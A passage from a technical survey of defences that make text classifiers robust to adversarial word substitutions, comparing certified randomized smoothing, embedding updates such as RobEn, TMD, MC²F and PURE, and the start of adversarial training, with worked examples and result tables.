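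The calculation is simplest when all n copies agree. If the true share is p, the chance of n unanimous votes is pⁿ. For 99.9% confidence, the verifier sets pⁿ to 0.001 and solves for p, which gives a lower bound of 0.001^(1/n). This bound is 0.933 for 100 copies and 0.993 for 1,000. A unanimous vote of 100 copies is therefore enough to certify five changes but not six, which require at least 307 copies.

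Dissenting votes lower the bound further. If 950 of 1,000 copies agree, the bound is about 0.925, which still just covers five changes.

### Deleting words to cover insertions

Masking offers no protection against inserted words. If an attacker adds one word to a 100-word text, every masked copy has 101 positions and can never match a masked copy of the original. Deleting words removes their positions, so copies of texts with different lengths can match. Zhuoqun Huang and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 as RS-Del and applied it to text the following year as CERT-ED.

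RS-Del deletes each word independently with probability ψ and classifies many such random copies of a text by majority vote. If an attacker inserts r words, a copy of the altered text loses all of them with probability ψʳ, and is then equivalent to a random copy of the original. A class that won a share p of the votes on the original therefore keeps at least ψʳ × p. With ψ = 0.9 and five inserted words, ψ⁵ is 0.590, so p must exceed 0.5 / 0.590 = 0.847 to guarantee that the class keeps its majority.

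Substitutions follow the same logic as in masking, with D = 1 − ψʳ, so five substitutions require a share of 0.910, while five deletions require only 0.705. Substitution is the hardest case because it removes a word the model may have relied on and also adds a new one. At this deletion rate, a text that passes the test for five substitutions also passes for any mixture of five insertions, deletions and substitutions.

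A fixed rate wastes the potential of long texts. With ψ = 0.9, no text can have a certificate for more than six substitutions, whatever its length, because 0.9⁷ is below 0.5. But a model can often classify a 1,000-word review from far fewer than 100 words. *AdaptDel*, from November 2025, therefore raises the rate with the length |x| of the text:

ψ(x) = max(ψ₀, 1 − m/|x|),

where ψ₀ is a minimum rate and m is the average number of words to keep from a long text. On IMDB, where reviews average 231 words, ψ₀ = 0.9 goes with m = 23. A 1,000-word review then has a deletion rate of 0.977, which in principle allows a certificate for 29 substitutions.

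The proof becomes harder because an insertion changes the length of the text and with it the deletion rate. Random deletion may therefore be likely to produce a given fragment from the original text but unlikely to produce it from the altered text. *AdaptDel* assumes the worst case, in which the correct votes fall on the fragments that the attack makes rarest, up to the observed share of correct votes. Finding this worst case is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items by weight and value. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the same formulation for random changes to text in general, and in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* they extend it to inputs that combine text with an image.

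The AdaptDel+ variant sorts texts into groups by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group. The search takes 8 to 12 hours on one graphics card but runs only once. The table compares the methods on film reviews and SpamAssassin emails, with RoBERTa as the base classifier and 5,000 copies per text. Misclassified texts count as zero in the average number of certified changes. For RanMASK, this average covers substitutions only.

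| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | Average certified changes | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | undefended | 93.5% | – | – |
| IMDB | RanMASK | 86.9% | 2.33 | 13.3 s |
| IMDB | fixed-rate deletion | 88.3% | 2.35 | 3.3 s |
| IMDB | AdaptDel | 88.0% | 2.86 | 2.9 s |
| IMDB | AdaptDel+ | 88.1% | 2.77 | 1.8 s |
| SpamAssassin | undefended | 98.0% | – | – |
| SpamAssassin | RanMASK | 97.7% | 5.09 | 13.9 s |
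| SpamAssassin | fixed-rate deletion | 97.8% | 5.03 | 3.3 s |
| SpamAssassin | AdaptDel | 97.7% | 6.25 | 4.1 s |
| SpamAssassin | AdaptDel+ | 96.9% | 12.35 | 1.9 s |

Deletion is faster than masking because its copies are short, while a masked copy keeps its full length.

*AdaptDel* reports an improvement of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the number of altered texts that a typical certificate covers. That is true for spam, where the median rose from about 10³⁹ with fixed-rate deletion to 10⁷³ with AdaptDel+. On IMDB, all four methods stayed between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, and the average certificate covers changes to only about 1% of a review. Spam seems to be easy to recognise from a few words, whereas the verdict of a film review may depend on one or two sentences. Predicting the star rating of a Yelp review is harder still, and on that task AdaptDel lowered clean accuracy from 69.3% to 57.0% and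 certified less than one change on average.

The longer certificates didn't make the classifier better at resisting actual attacks. In a test on 200 IMDB reviews, TextFooler cut accuracy from 86.0% to 48.5% for AdaptDel and from 88.0% to 53.0% for fixed-rate deletion. The difference between the two methods is too small to mean much with so few reviews.

### Random synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020), the earliest of these methods, makes its copies by replacing every word with a random neighbour. It assumes the attacker can change every word, but only to synonyms on a list the defender knows.

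Each word has a list of synonyms that the attacker may use and a larger set of neighbours from which SAFER draws. If "riveting" and "gripping" have nearly the same neighbours, it makes little difference which of them appears in the text, because the random copies will be nearly the same. Let q be the share of neighbours that a word has in common with its least similar synonym. When the attacker can change R words, the vote share of any class moves by at most

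Q = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R,

where the product runs over the R words with the smallest overlaps. The winning class may lose Q and a rival may gain Q, so the answer is safe if the gap between them exceeds 2Q. Ye and colleagues proved that no better bound is possible from the vote shares alone.

SAFER needs overlaps very close to 1. If ten words of a review have synonyms and each has an overlap of 0.98, the product is 0.817, Q is 0.183, and the winning class needs a lead of 0.366. If the overlaps were only 0.90, Q would be 0.651 and the required lead would be 1.30, which is impossible.

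SAFER finds a word's neighbours by following chains of synonyms. Any word that can be reached this way from "riveting" counts as connected to it, and SAFER takes the closest K connected words as its neighbours. If a connected group has fewer than K words, all its members have the same neighbours, so their overlap is exactly 1 and swapping one member for another has no effect on the vote.

The choice of K involves a trade-off, which Ye and colleagues measured on IMDB with a convolutional network:

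| Maximum neighbours (K) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

With BERT as the base classifier and K = 100, certified accuracy reached 87.35%, compared with 91% clean accuracy for an undefended BERT. This was impressive for a model that interval bounds could not handle. But certified accuracy depends heavily on the synonym list. When Zhao and colleagues tested SAFER on IMDB with the more complicated list from Jia's group and a stricter confidence level, its certified accuracy was 69.20%.

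Long chains of synonyms are a likely reason for SAFER's losses on ordinary text. "Riveting" leads to "gripping", then "tight", then "narrow", so "utterly riveting" could become "utterly narrow" in a random copy of a film review. Zhao and colleagues blame such links between unrelated words for the losses. On their curve of clean against certified accuracy, SAFER's clean accuracy drops from 96% to 82% as its settings increasingly favour robustness.

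### Noise in a learned space

Zhao's own method, CISS, keeps the synonym list but adds randomness to a numerical representation of the text instead of to its words. A shallow network, the encoder, maps the text to a point in a semantic space. CISS creates many noisy versions of this point by adding Gaussian noise, and BERT classifies each one.

To get a certificate, CISS compares two distances. Interval bounds on the encoder give the furthest that any permitted combination of swaps can move the point. The votes give the distance over which the majority is certain to hold,

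R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the size of the noise, p is the lower bound on the winner's share, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a bell curve has a share p of its area. If p is 0.977 and σ is 1, R is 2. The text gets a certificate if no combination of swaps can move its point by more than that.

The intervals stay fairly tight because they pass through only the shallow encoder. BERT comes after the noise, and the proof uses only its votes. During training, CISS adds a penalty whenever the swaps can move a point further than R, so the encoder learns to place synonyms close together relative to the noise. As a result, the amount of noise has little effect on certified accuracy, which stayed between 90.1% and 90.5% in a smaller test on Yelp as σ rose from 0.5 to 4.

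With Jia's synonym list and no limit on the number of swaps, CISS had a certified accuracy of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp, compared with 69.20% and 80.63% for SAFER. Under a strong substitution attack, CISS's accuracy was 78.29% on IMDB and 91.72% on Yelp, so fewer than 2% of the reviews in each dataset were classified correctly under attack but not certified. CISS also lost less clean accuracy for each gain in robustness, and its trade-off curve runs close to the line where clean and robust accuracy are equal.

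The improvement has two drawbacks. CISS has to train its own encoder and connect it to the classifier, so it doesn't work on a model that the defender can only query. It also uses 30,050 noisy copies of each text, six times as many as SAFER. Large samples matter because R grows slowly with the number of votes. With σ = 1 and 99.9% confidence, the proven distance R is about 2.5 for 1,000 unanimous votes and about 3.5 for 30,000.

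### Large language models as classifiers

Masking suits BERT, which learned to fill gaps, but it produces very odd input for a chatbot. *CluCERT*, from December 2025, tries to certify large language models by giving them complete sentences. It tested ChatGPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, through its public interface, with instructions to answer only with a class, such as "positive" or "negative". The procedure has five steps:

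1. A language model ranks the words of the text by importance, and CluCERT keeps a fixed number of them.
2. CluCERT makes 1,000 copies of the shortened text. In each one it masks some words at random and fills the gaps with synonyms, mainly from WordNet.
3. It groups the copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group.
4. The model classifies the remaining copies and the majority wins.
5. CluCERT computes the certified number of changes from the votes, with a formula much like RanMASK's.

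CluCERT certified an average of 3.51 changes on AG News and 1.58 on SST-2, compared with 2.78 and 1.24 for RanMASK on the same shortened texts. Grouping the copies accounts for a small part of the gain, since CluCERT without it still averaged 3.38 and 1.51. With the open model Vicuna as the classifier, clean accuracy was 84.3% on AG News and 91.0% on SST-2. CluCERT was about 6.8 times faster than SelfDenoise, an earlier method that uses a language model to fill in the masked words.

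CluCERT's guarantee is weaker than the word "certified" suggests. It covers changes to the shortened text, but an attacker changes the full text, and one altered word could change which words are kept. CluCERT also scales D by an estimated factor, as RanMASK does. The proof defines this factor as a worst case, but the experiments use the winning label's share of the votes instead, which assumes that a copy's vote is independent of whether the copy contains an attacked word.

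CluCERT's use of WordNet synonyms seems to cause a more basic problem. The proof assumes that copies of the original and attacked texts are identical when all the changed words are masked. This holds if CluCERT fills each gap using only the visible words, as BERT would, but a WordNet synonym depends on the word it replaces. If the attacker changes "riveting" to "gripping" and CluCERT masks that position, it may fill the gap with a synonym of "gripping", such as "tight", that it would not have chosen for "riveting". CluCERT's figures are therefore better treated as estimates of robustness than as proofs.

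### A guarantee about an imaginary vote

One objection to all these methods is that the certificate doesn't protect the model itself. BERT remains as easy to fool as before, so a service gets the benefit only if it puts every incoming text to the vote. The sample sizes and confidence levels also vary, which makes the published results hard to compare:

| Method | What the attacker may do | Copies per text | Confidence |
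|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | swap any number of words for listed synonyms | 5,000 | 99% |
| CISS | swap any number of words for listed synonyms | 30,050 | 99.9% |
| AdaptDel | make a few insertions, deletions or substitutions | 5,000 | 95% |
| CluCERT | change a few words of the shortened text | 1,000 | 95% |

At a thousand copies a second, SAFER would take 5 seconds per text and CISS 30. A service could use fewer copies for everyday answers and reserve the large samples for certificates, but this exposes a gap in the guarantee. The certificate applies to the vote over all possible copies, which is too large to run. It proves that the right class would get more than half of that vote after an attack, but the share could be only 51%. In that case, with two classes, a sample of 100 copies produces the wrong majority about 38% of the time, and a sample of 5,000 about 8%. An attacker who can resubmit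 the text gets a new sample each time. CISS reduces this risk by declining to answer when the vote is too close.

The gap is probably small in practice, because the proof assumes that the attacker flips every vote they can. Real attacks should usually leave the correct class with a larger lead than this worst case.

The confidence level is a separate limitation. At 95%, the procedure wrongly certifies up to one in 20 of the texts that shouldn't be certified, while an interval-bound proof has no such error rate. Raising the confidence to 99.9% lowers that limit to one in 1,000 and, for a unanimous vote, takes only 2.3 times as many copies to prove the same share.

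### Five words can change everything or nothing

The other objection is that methods that count changed words certify against every possible replacement, including ones that reverse the meaning, such as "tedious" for "riveting". Zeng and colleagues define an adversarial example as one that keeps the original meaning, but their bound doesn't depend on that condition. With random deletion, the certificate also covers inserting "not".

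The difficulty is clearest in mathematics problems. *CluCERT* reports an average of 1.16 certified changes on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with each numerical answer treated as a class. Taken literally, a certificate for one changed word would prove that the model gives the same answer when "three apples" becomes "four apples", even though a model that does arithmetic correctly should give a different one.

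Changing five words rarely moves a news item from Sports to World, so a large certificate on AG News is a good sign. In a short film review like those in SST-2, changing one word may change the correct class, and a classifier that labels the review correctly before and after can't have a certificate covering that change. RanMASK's lower median on SST-2 may be partly due to the task rather than a failure of the method.

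The edit count can also be too strict. A paraphrase that replaces 20 words of a 100-word text may mean exactly the same thing, but a certificate for five changes does not cover it. *AdaptDel* acknowledges that the number of edits is only a stand-in for similarity of meaning.

SAFER and CISS avoid most of this trouble because their synonym lists limit the attacker to words of similar meaning, though the attacker can replace any number of words. But their guarantee covers only listed words, and BERT-Attack often uses others. A defender who can't predict the attacker's vocabulary has to accept a guarantee that covers changes to only a handful of words, including some changes that should alter the answer.

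## Changing the word embeddings

A majority vote over altered copies of a text protects a service only if the service runs the whole vote on every text. A functional update, such as changing the word embeddings, modifies the model itself so that a single run is harder to fool.

### Updates and filters

Write the classifier as f(x) = g(e(x)), where e turns a text x into embeddings and g turns those embeddings into a class. A functional update replaces f with

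f′(x) = g′(e′(x)),

where e′ differs from e, or g′ from g, or both, and f′ still returns a class for every text. An embedding update is one that changes e.

A filter rewrites the text before it reaches the model and leaves e and g unchanged, so the system computes f(T(x)). A spelling checker is one example. *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024) instead uses a large language model to rewrite the text before classification. Unlike most embedding updates, a filter works even when the defender can only query the model.

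Synonym encoding can be seen as changing either the input or the model, because replacing every "riveting" with "gripping" produces the same output as assigning both words one embedding. It counts as an update because engineers train the classifier on encoded text. Without the encoding, the trained classifier would receive words that were absent from its training data.

### One code for a group of synonyms

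Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, build the codes from a set of word vectors adjusted to keep antonyms apart:

1. Sort the dictionary from the most to the least frequent word.
2. Take the next word without a code and find up to ten neighbours within a distance of 0.5.
3. If any neighbour has a code, give the word the code of the nearest one. Otherwise the word becomes its own code.
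4. Give the same code to every neighbour that still lacks one.

Suppose "tight" is the most frequent word in its area. The procedure makes "tight" its own code and assigns the same code to its neighbour "gripping". When the procedure reaches "riveting", the nearest word that already has a code is "gripping", so "riveting" also becomes "tight". The classifier then trains on reviews that end "utterly tight" and has to learn that this phrase is often praise.

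On IMDB film reviews, this lowered BERT's clean accuracy from 92.3% to 89.5% and raised its accuracy under the PWWS attack from 40.7% to 89.3%. On AG News, clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack rose from 68.0% to 88.5%. On Yahoo Answers, a set of questions in ten topics, clean accuracy fell from 77.7% to 76.2% and accuracy under attack rose from 34.3% to 66.8%. Each attack covered only 200 texts.

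Some synonyms still get different codes. If two groups already have codes when the procedure reaches a word between them, that word joins only one, and an attacker can still swap it for a neighbour in the other. Sorting by frequency reduces this problem for the words that matter most, and the defence was much weaker with a random order.

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) describes a general trade-off between stability and fidelity. Its method, RobEn, splits the system into a fixed encoder and a model trained on the encoder's codes. The encoder needs stability, meaning that all altered versions of a text get few different codes, and fidelity, meaning that different texts keep different codes. Giving every word the same code would be perfectly stable but useless, because the model could not tell words apart.

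They built encoders for misspellings, where the attacker may make one edit to each word but not change its first or last letter. "Aut" could come from "at" or "aunt", so a perfectly stable encoder has to put both words in the same group. Merging every pair of words that share a misspelling creates chains, which also join "at" and "about" even though those two share none. A second version, agglomerative clustering, merges two groups only when the gain in stability outweighs the loss of fidelity. The table gives averages over six language tasks with BERT.

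| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy over all versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.2% | 6.6% | – |
| spelling corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% | – |
| RobEn, all linked words merged | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| RobEn, agglomerative | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The last column is exact, although a short film review has about 10⁹⁷ permitted versions on average. For 66% of these reviews, every version has the same code, so one run of the classifier is enough to check them all. Most other texts have only a few possible codes. RobEn is therefore an embedding update that also yields certificates, without the loose bounds that make BERT so hard to verify. However, it lowers clean accuracy by ten points, and by more than 15 on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

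Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend easily to synonyms, but they tested it only on misspellings.

### Pulling synonyms together

Merging is all or nothing. Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, instead move synonyms closer together during training and push other words away. For each word w, their triplet loss is

L(w) = (average distance to synonyms) − (average of min(distance, α) over random words) + α.

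The cap α stops training from pushing words apart forever. For BERT, α is about 1.04, or 70% of the average distance between words before training. Suppose "riveting" has synonyms at distances 0.6 and 0.8, and the random words "tax" and "Tuesday" lie at 0.9 and 1.5. The synonym distances average 0.7, and the random words' distances, capped at 0.9 and 1.04, average 0.97, so the loss is 0.7 − 0.97 + 1.04 = 0.77. If training moves both synonyms to 0.1 and "tax" beyond 1.04, the loss falls to 0.1.

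Training minimises the ordinary classification error plus the average triplet loss over the words of the text. It doesn't require generating attacks, and the method adds no computation after training. The synonyms' embeddings remain slightly apart, so later layers can still distinguish them if the task requires it, but an attacker may also still find a synonym swap that changes the prediction.

### When "good" and "superb" share a vector

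Giving two words the same vector is harmless only if the task never depends on the difference between them. In an example from Jones and colleagues, an encoder can give 2 and 6 the same code if the task is to tell odd from even, but not if the task is to find the remainder after division by 3.

Giving similar words the same vector can also make star ratings harder to predict. Suppose 100 reviews contain only "The food was good", and 70 of them have four stars and 30 have five. Another 100 contain only "The food was superb", and 10 of them have four stars and 90 have five. A classifier that distinguishes the words can predict four stars for the first group and five for the second, which is correct for 160 of the 200 reviews. If the words share a vector, it has to make the same prediction for all 200, and the best one, five stars, is correct for only 120. Accuracy drops from 80% to 60%, and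 no later layer can recover the lost accuracy. If the task were only to separate positive reviews from negative ones, merging the words would not reduce accuracy.

Yang and colleagues tested both methods on a five-star version of the Yelp reviews. The table shows a convolutional network's clean accuracy, then its accuracy under PWWS.

| Task | Ordinary training | Synonym encoding | Triplet loss |
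|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, 2 classes | 89.7% / 0.6% | 87.6% / 62.2% | 88.1% / 81.1% |
| Yelp, 5 star ratings | 62.7% / 1.1% | 60.1% / 34.9% | 59.9% / 56.7% |
| Yahoo Answers, 10 topics | 72.6% / 6.8% | 70.1% / 53.8% | 69.4% / 65.1% |

The two methods lost 2.6 and 2.8 points of clean accuracy on star ratings, compared with 2.1 and 1.6 on IMDB and 2.5 and 3.2 on topics. The damage in practice seems much milder than in the example. Most reviews contain more evidence than one adjective, and a strict distance limit may keep "good" and "superb" in separate groups. Accuracy also ignores the size of an error, since predicting five stars for a four-star review counts the same as predicting one star.

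The scores under attack should also be read with some caution. If an attacker changes "superb" to "good" in a five-star review, four stars may be the right answer for the new text, but the test still counts five as correct, which rewards a model for ignoring the change.

Wang, Jin and colleagues tested whether merging loses important distinctions by replacing 10% of the words in AG News items with arbitrary words. A convolutional network lost only 2.4% of its accuracy. This is weak evidence about ratings, because a news item usually has many words that point to its topic.

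### Moving the embedding of a whole text

Another approach corrects the summary embedding that the classifier receives, rather than working on individual words. It assumes that ordinary texts occupy a small part of the embedding space, called a manifold, and that attacks push a text off this manifold.

Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, learn the manifold with a generator, a network that turns random numbers into realistic embeddings. During training, a second network tries to tell these from the embeddings of real texts, and the generator improves until it can't. Embeddings form separate clusters, so the generator also receives a cluster number, and a third network learns to recognise the cluster of any embedding. Their defence, TMD, then handles a new text in four steps:

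1. The unchanged language model computes the text's embedding t.
2. The third network picks the cluster.
3. The generator produces a set of random candidates from that cluster.
4. The unchanged classifier labels the candidate closest to t and never receives t itself.

The separate clusters were essential. When the generator could produce only one connected region, BERT's accuracy under BERT-Attack on IMDB was 4.3%, compared with 33.7% for the full method.

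*Breaking the Adversarial Robustness-Performance Trade-off in Text Classification via Manifold Purification* (Dang and Ma, 2025) describes MC²F, which corrects only suspicious embeddings. It calculates how likely an embedding is with a normalizing flow, a reversible transformation between a Gaussian and the distribution of real embeddings. For example, suppose a one-dimensional flow doubles every number. An embedding at 4 then comes from 2 in the Gaussian, where the density is 0.054. Doubling spreads the points out, which halves the density to 0.027, compared with 0.199 at the centre. If the density is below a threshold, MC²F treats the text as altered.

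A solver then searches for the shortest path from the flagged embedding back to the manifold. MC²F learns its own measure of length, which can make a step count as longer in some directions than in others. If a vertical step counts as three times as long as a horizontal one, three steps sideways make a shorter path than two steps up. The measure also varies across the space, because several small networks each specialise in part of it.

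Training adjusts the flow and the measure of length but leaves the language model and classifier alone. It minimises the sum of three terms:

- The density term makes the embeddings of clean texts likely under the flow.
- The shape term penalises the flow for tearing the manifold apart or joining separate pieces.
- The consistency term compares the classifier's probabilities for a clean embedding, p, with those for the same embedding after an attack and a correction, q. It equals 2 arccos(Σ√(pᵢqᵢ)), which is 0 if they agree. For p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.6, 0.4), it is about 0.73.

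The table compares BERT classifiers with and without each defence. The undefended classifiers in the TMD tests often score higher, partly because Nguyen and Luu limited how many words an attack could change.

| Defence and dataset | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMD, AG News | 94.4% → 94.3% | 27.9% → 50.0% | 39.0% → 55.2% |
| TMD, IMDB | 92.2% → 92.2% | 2.3% → 44.2% | 1.0% → 33.7% |
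| TMD, Yelp | 95.3% → 95.2% | 10.5% → 40.9% | 2.8% → 28.6% |
| MC²F, SST-2 | 92.7% → 92.7% | 6.1% → 52.6% | 3.8% → 40.1% |
| MC²F, AG News | 94.7% → 95.1% | 14.7% → 53.8% | 4.1% → 45.3% |
| MC²F, Yelp | 95.2% → 95.3% | 5.2% → 54.0% | 5.4% → 48.5% |

MC²F also did better under TextBugger, which mixes word swaps with misspellings, scoring between 61.5% and 64.3%.

### Has MC²F ended the trade-off?

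MC²F made three standard attacks much less successful on three datasets without measurably reducing clean accuracy. These results do not establish Dang and Ma's broader claim that it resolves the long-standing conflict between robustness and clean accuracy. MC²F still improves on Subspace Defense, the strongest defence they compared it with, which was less robust and lost between 0.9 and 1.7 points of clean accuracy.

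Keeping clean accuracy nearly unchanged isn't entirely new. In 2022, TMD changed it by at most 0.23 points across three language models and three datasets. Dang and Ma did not include TMD in their comparison.

The design explains much of the result, because an embedding above the density threshold reaches the classifier unchanged and clean accuracy can change only through false alarms. If MC²F flags 5% of clean texts, clean accuracy can fall by at most five points, and flagged texts that keep their class don't lower it. The protection depends on a well-fitted flow. When Dang and Ma removed the shape term on AG News, clean accuracy fell to 93.4%, below that of the undefended model, and accuracy under TextFooler fell to 32.9%.

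A stricter threshold would send more attacks to the solver, but also more clean texts. Dang and Ma report results for only one setting, so the size of this trade-off is unclear. Robustness could still improve considerably, since BERT-Attack still reduces accuracy on SST-2 from 92.7% to 40.1%.

A more serious doubt is whether MC²F can withstand attackers who know about it. It shares a weakness with density-based detectors such as RDE, which missed many more attacks when the attacker continued until the classifier was confident in the wrong class. Such a text may lie well inside the normal region of the wrong class, in which case MC²F would leave it uncorrected. Dang and Ma's attacks did query the defended system, but none was designed to get past its threshold. Research on images sets a higher standard. *MANI-Pure* (2025), which also purifies inputs, reports its main results under several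 strong adaptive attacks.

The evidence that clean and altered texts are separable is also mixed. The two groups look distinct in two-dimensional plots of SST-2 embeddings, but Dang and Ma also report a Jensen–Shannon divergence of only 0.00096 between them, where 0 means identical distributions and complete separation gives at least 0.69. This is still 12 times the value for two random halves of the clean texts. Measuring each dimension separately could hide a larger difference, but even a clear shift in the average does not guarantee that a threshold can classify individual texts correctly.

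Without its consistency term, which uses attacked embeddings, MC²F still had 48.6% accuracy under TextFooler on AG News, compared with 53.8% for the full method. This weakens the likely objection that MC²F simply learned to undo familiar attacks.

### Removing the dominant direction

PURE changes every text's embeddings and needs no attack examples. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* that the embeddings of a text's tokens tend to share one dominant direction, to which very common words contribute heavily. They suspect that attackers exploit this direction.

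PURE puts the last-layer embeddings of the tokens into a table X, with one row per token. It finds the dominant direction v, a list of numbers of length 1, and subtracts each row's component along it:

X ← X − (Xv)vᵀ.

For example, if three tokens have embeddings (4, 1), (2, 1) and (2, −3), their dominant direction is (1, 0), so PURE sets the first number in each to zero, leaving (0, 1), (0, 1) and (0, −3). A version of self-attention with no trainable weights then mixes these vectors, and their average goes to the classification layer. Engineers fine-tune the whole model as usual with these steps in place.

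The changed embeddings are closer to isotropic, meaning that no direction dominates. Wang, Xiao and colleagues' estimate of how far the embeddings depart from isotropy fell from 0.129 to 0.008. They describe the result as closer to a Gaussian. A round Gaussian cloud is isotropic, but the lower estimate doesn't show that the embeddings follow a bell curve.

They tested BERT on complete test sets, whereas most of the results above come from samples of 200 or 1,000 texts. The task in SUBJ is to tell subjective sentences from objective ones. CR and MR contain product and film reviews. The task in MRPC is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases, and in SICK it is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

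| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.1% → 90.9% | 6.3% → 30.4% | 13.8% → 36.0% |
| SUBJ | 97.4% → 96.8% | 25.3% → 67.9% | 42.0% → 73.8% |
| CR | 92.3% → 88.8% | 4.0% → 37.2% | 10.6% → 33.5% |
| MR | 85.6% → 85.6% | 5.4% → 25.9% | 13.2% → 31.6% |
| MRPC | 84.4% → 82.2% | 2.3% → 17.2% | 4.4% → 18.6% |
| SICK | 86.9% → 84.3% | 20.8% → 38.7% | 25.1% → 39.6% |

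Clean accuracy fell on five of the six datasets, by up to 3.5 points. Wang, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this drop and explain that the dominant direction also carries some useful information. PURE is only slightly slower than ordinary fine-tuning, taking 1.2 times as long to train and 1.1 times as long to classify a text.

Removing the dominant direction accounts for only part of the gain. On SST-2, accuracy under TextFooler was 10.3% with the removal step alone, 16.1% with the mixing step alone and 30.4% with both. PURE finds the direction by a fast method that uses random projections, and this randomness also contributes to the defense. With an exact calculation, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 30.4% to 24.5% on SST-2. On MRPC it fell from 17.2% to 3.9%, close to the undefended model's 2.3%, so nearly all the protection there depends on the random method.

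Wang, Xiao and colleagues suggest that unpredictable results make the attacker's search harder. If so, an attacker might partly overcome this by repeating each query and averaging the scores. This may also work against TMD, which draws random candidates.

PURE also improves robustness much less for Qwen2.5, a more recent model that generates text. Qwen2.5's accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 rose only from 5.7% to 9.1%, and its accuracy under TextBugger didn't improve. Removing three directions instead of one raised the TextFooler figure to 13.2%. Removing five barely raised it further and cut clean accuracy from 93.5% to 87.6%. All the models in these tests had fewer than a billion parameters.

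### Frozen parts and word pieces

The methods differ in how much of an existing system engineers have to retrain:

| Method | Trained | Frozen | Added for each new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym encoding, RobEn | classifier, on encoded text | table of codes | looking up the codes |
| Triplet loss | word embeddings and classifier | nothing | nothing |
| TMD | generator and its two helper networks | language model and classifier | generating candidates |
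| MC²F | flow and measure of length | language model and classifier | a density, and a path if flagged |
| PURE | whole model | nothing | finding and removing one direction |

RobEn's table of codes is reusable, so one table served all six tasks. Nguyen and Luu acknowledge that generating candidates slows TMD. MC²F's path search is probably slow too, but the first version of Dang and Ma's paper gives no running times.

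BERT splits some words into pieces, which affects these methods differently. If it splits "riveting" into "rivet" and "ing", the word has no embedding of its own for the triplet loss to move, and moving the embedding of "ing" would also affect "boring". Yang and colleagues had to modify BERT's vocabulary before training the model.

Synonym encoding and RobEn avoid this by replacing whole words before BERT splits them. RobEn replaces each word with the most frequent word in its group, so BERT receives words it was pretrained on. This is especially useful for misspellings, which can change the number of pieces a word is split into. Jones and colleagues note that such changes rule out both gradient-based adversarial training and the usual verification bounds for BERT.

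TMD and MC²F work on one embedding for the whole text, so the number of pieces a word is split into doesn't affect them. PURE uses one row per piece, so a rare word split into three pieces may have more influence on the dominant direction than a common word kept as one.

### Synonyms outside the defender's list

If the defender has merged "riveting" with "gripping", "absorbing", "engrossing" and "enthralling", and the attacker uses "spellbinding", the merger gives no protection, because "spellbinding" still has its own vector. The triplet loss could make matters worse, because it treats randomly chosen words as unrelated and training may therefore push an unlisted synonym further away.

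Such gaps are likely in practice. Synonym encoding uses at most ten neighbours per word and the triplet method eight, while TextFooler uses up to 50. Both methods got their high scores in tests where the attacker and defender used the same synonyms.

Results for ASCC, which trains a model on blends of listed synonyms' embeddings, suggest how much it matters whether the attack and defence share synonym lists. With shared lists, Yang and colleagues measured 74.0% accuracy under PWWS on IMDB. Nguyen and Luu did not restrict PWWS to a shared list and measured only 15.1%, even though they let it change at most 10% of the words. They tested BERT rather than the convolutional network Yang and colleagues used, so the lists may not explain the whole difference. But on AG News, their BERT classifier did worse under PWWS with ASCC than with no defence, at 32.8% compared with 39.2%.

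TMD, MC²F and PURE do not use a synonym list, so in principle they apply to any synonym, but they give no guarantee for any particular word.

A longer list helps only partly. When Wang, Jin and colleagues raised the distance limit above 0.5, accuracy under attack began to fall because the groups took in words that weren't synonyms. Misspellings are easier to cover, since a simple rule generates every single-letter edit, but the encoder still covers only the edits its designers planned for. Jones and colleagues had to build a new set of codes to handle words with their inner letters shuffled.

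## Retraining the model on perturbed inputs

Adversarial training searches for harmful input changes as the model learns and teaches it to classify the changed inputs correctly, rather than relying on a fixed table of synonym codes. It can adjust every weight and usually produces an ordinary classifier that runs once per text.

### The min-max objective

Let θ stand for the model's weights, e(x) for the embeddings of a training text x, and y for its correct class. Adversarial training looks for

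min_θ average over (x, y) of [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(g_θ(e(x) + δ), y) ].

Here δ is a shift in the embeddings, ‖δ‖ is its length, and L is the loss, which measures the model's error. The inner maximum is the largest loss that any shift of length ε or less can cause. The outer minimum is over the weights, so training minimizes the average worst-case loss. With ε = 0, this is ordinary training.

Suppose the score for "positive" exceeds the score for "negative" by 1.0 on a favourable review, and a shift in the embeddings can lower this margin by at most 2 per unit of distance. If shifts are limited to a distance of ε = 0.25, the worst one lowers the margin to 0.5. The usual loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), then rises from 0.31 to 0.47. Adversarial training changes the weights to reduce the loss under the worst shift, which is 0.47 here.

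A deep network has no simple formula for the worst shift, so training searches for it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step moves δ a distance α in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If δ is then longer than ε, PGD shortens it to length ε.

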